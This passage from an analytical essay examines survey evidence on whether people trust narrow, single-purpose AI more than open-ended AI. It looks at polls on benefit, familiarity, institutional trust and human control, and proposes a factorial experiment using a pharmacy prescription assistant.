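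Some figures from international surveys also don't distinguish between single-purpose and open-ended AI. In a study published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 46% of people surveyed across 47 countries said they were willing to trust AI systems. That figure doesn't show whether people would trust a system more if it had only one job. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 32 countries, reports opinions about "products and services using AI", which could mean a spam filter or a chatbot. On average, 54% said such products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, but the figure doesn't show which products they had in mind.

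More specific survey questions can get different answers even when they don't mention a narrow purpose. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 24% expected this for school education. Each field includes hundreds of possible uses, so neither is a narrow purpose.

Specific wording can also make answers more negative. In the October survey, 45% of Americans viewed AI unfavourably, but 75% were concerned about bad actors using it for things like cyberattacks. The most appealing use in the same survey (68%) was finding useful information more easily, which is one of the least bounded things AI does. People seem to respond mainly to the benefit or harm in the question. Opinion of AI in general can also change quickly. Navigator Research found that unfavourable views led favourable ones by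 nine points in September but trailed them by one point a month later, though what AI systems could do had presumably changed little.

Commentators sometimes combine narrowness and benefit in a single claim, but people don't see every narrow use of AI as beneficial. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* says that people feel more positive about "well-defined AI use cases with tangible benefits", such as assessing cancer risk. In the British survey, 86% of people thought that use was beneficial, but fewer than half thought the same of assessing welfare claims, which is also well defined.

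### Polls on human control and superhuman AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), they called this "extremely" or "very" important. The question mentioned no tradeoff, so it was easy to agree with, but only about half of respondents said the same about promoting innovation.

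CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a milder form of this attitude, with people fairly comfortable with AI playing a role as long as it does not make "the final call".

A few pollsters ask directly about more powerful systems. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% of Americans said developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable.

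None of these questions is directly about unlimited scope. "Human control" and "act on their own" concern autonomy, which a narrow system can also have. A self-driving lorry does one job without human direction, while a general chatbot that only answers questions covers far more subjects but takes no action. "Superhuman" concerns ability. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades without causing much alarm, so people who worry about superhuman AI are probably imagining a system that is powerful, independent and general at once, and these polls cannot show which of those qualities worries them.

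Researchers could ask people directly, "Would you trust this assistant more, less or about the same if it could only do the job you use it for?" The answers would be easier to interpret than answers to questions about human control, although many respondents would not have thought about this before.

### The reasons people give

Judging by their free-text survey answers, few Americans give open-endedness as their reason for distrusting AI. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common concern, which 27% raised, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17%, or about a tenth of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI.

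One man in his sixties, writing about society being too slow to regulate AI, said the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". Someone could say the same about a fast-changing technology with a single use, so his comment is not specifically an objection to open-endedness. It comes close to one, though, since nobody can list what a system without limits might do.

Others see AI's breadth as an advantage. A woman in her twenties who rated the benefits as high wrote that AI could be used "by individuals, by corporations, by governments", to study the past and shape the future. People can also fear a narrow system that works well and whose purpose they understand. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks "running up and down I-35".

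There is better evidence that people worry about function creep, at least where their data is involved. In the British survey, 56% were concerned that facial recognition in policing would gather personal information that could be shared with third parties, compared with 38% in the previous survey two years earlier, though the two samples were not identical. And 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Respondents chose from answers the researchers supplied, but people in the earlier contact-tracing survey raised similar worries in their own words.

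Facial recognition has a fairly narrow purpose, and 91% of people thought police use of it was beneficial. Some of them evidently still doubted that the information would stay with the police, which is a different worry from distrust of open-ended systems. A clearer statement of purpose would help them only if they believed that something enforced it.

### Other explanations for the differences

Perceived benefit explains some of the pattern. People favour using AI for weather forecasting and cancer detection, where it is easy to see how it could help. But people can see a benefit in an AI system without trusting it. Half of the British respondents thought mental health chatbots would give people faster support, yet only 36% considered them beneficial overall.

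Familiarity also matters, though not always in the same direction. In the British survey, people who had heard of a use tended to view it more favourably for six of the eight uses, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as age and income. The exceptions were police facial recognition and general-purpose models. The pattern may be due to people looking up technologies they already like. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars, but 75% were still concerned about them.

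Using AI does not reliably make people trust it either. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that trust fell as use grew. According to Rutgers, 48% of daily AI users are worried about AI, about the same share as Americans overall.

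Some people rely on AI without checking it, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) quotes the network's founder as saying that more than a quarter of Americans had acted in the past week on an AI answer they hadn't checked. Lee and See distinguish such reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and most opinion polls measure only trust.

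Distrust of institutions probably lowers trust in almost any AI system. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much confidence people had in American companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none", and 67% said the same about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Respondents who think of a technology company when they hear "AI" and a hospital when they hear "cancer scan" may be rating the two organisations.

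Differences between countries also suggest that something other than scope matters a great deal. A general chatbot is equally open-ended in every country, but trust varies widely. In Morning Consult's trust report, the share of people who trust AI exceeds the share who distrust it by about 50 percentage points on average in Africa, South America and Asia, while distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

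High stakes seem to make people more cautious, as with insurance claims, but don't fully explain the pattern. Missing a cancer can kill someone, and a false match can lead the police to arrest an innocent person, yet large majorities in Britain thought both uses beneficial. Advice about faith carries no physical danger, yet it was the least acceptable use on Pew's list. People seem to think that some matters should be left to humans, even if a machine could handle them well.

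### An experiment on scope

Researchers could separate these explanations with a factorial survey, in which respondents read descriptions that differ in several features, each chosen at random. Every respondent would read about a pharmacy assistant that handles repeat prescriptions, in one of these versions:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It can do nothing else | It also helps with anything else patients ask |
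| Benefit | It saves two days per order | It saves five minutes per order |
| Familiarity | The respondent tries a sample order first | The respondent only reads about it |
| Institution | A public health service runs it | A company that earns money from each refill runs it |
| Stakes | The order is for hay fever tablets | The order is for a blood thinner |

The researchers would tell all respondents that the assistant handles 999 in 1,000 repeat orders correctly, because some might otherwise assume that a specialist makes fewer mistakes or that a general assistant runs on a better model. They would then ask how much each respondent would trust the assistant with their next order. Because the task is the same in every version, a difference in trust between the two scopes could not come from one group imagining a more worrying job.

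The five features make 32 combinations, but the study would not need a large sample for each. With 3,200 respondents, 1,600 would see each scope, spread evenly over the other features. If half of one group trusted the assistant, a sample of this size would detect a five-point difference between the groups about four times in five. Testing whether scope matters more for blood thinners than for hay fever tablets would take about four times as many people, if the two effects also differed by five points.

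If people trusted the narrow and open-ended assistants equally but trusted the public health service much more than the company, open-endedness would not explain their answers well. If they trusted the assistant less when it could help with anything, scope would matter in its own right, at least for this task. Another group could read the same descriptions without the accuracy figure. If scope mattered only to this group, people would be using narrowness as a clue to quality.

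The researchers would also need to check that respondents had noticed the limit, since people can miss even a simple one, as in Mao and colleagues' experiment. Dropping respondents who failed the check could make the groups differ in other ways, so the researchers should also report results for the whole sample.

Researchers could also ask another random group only whether they trust "AI" to handle prescriptions, as a typical poll would. If this group gave lower ratings than people who read a full description of the general assistant, vague wording would account for some of the distrust that polls find. Finally, respondents could choose between ordering through the assistant and waiting ten minutes for a pharmacist, to show whether those who said they trusted it would use it.
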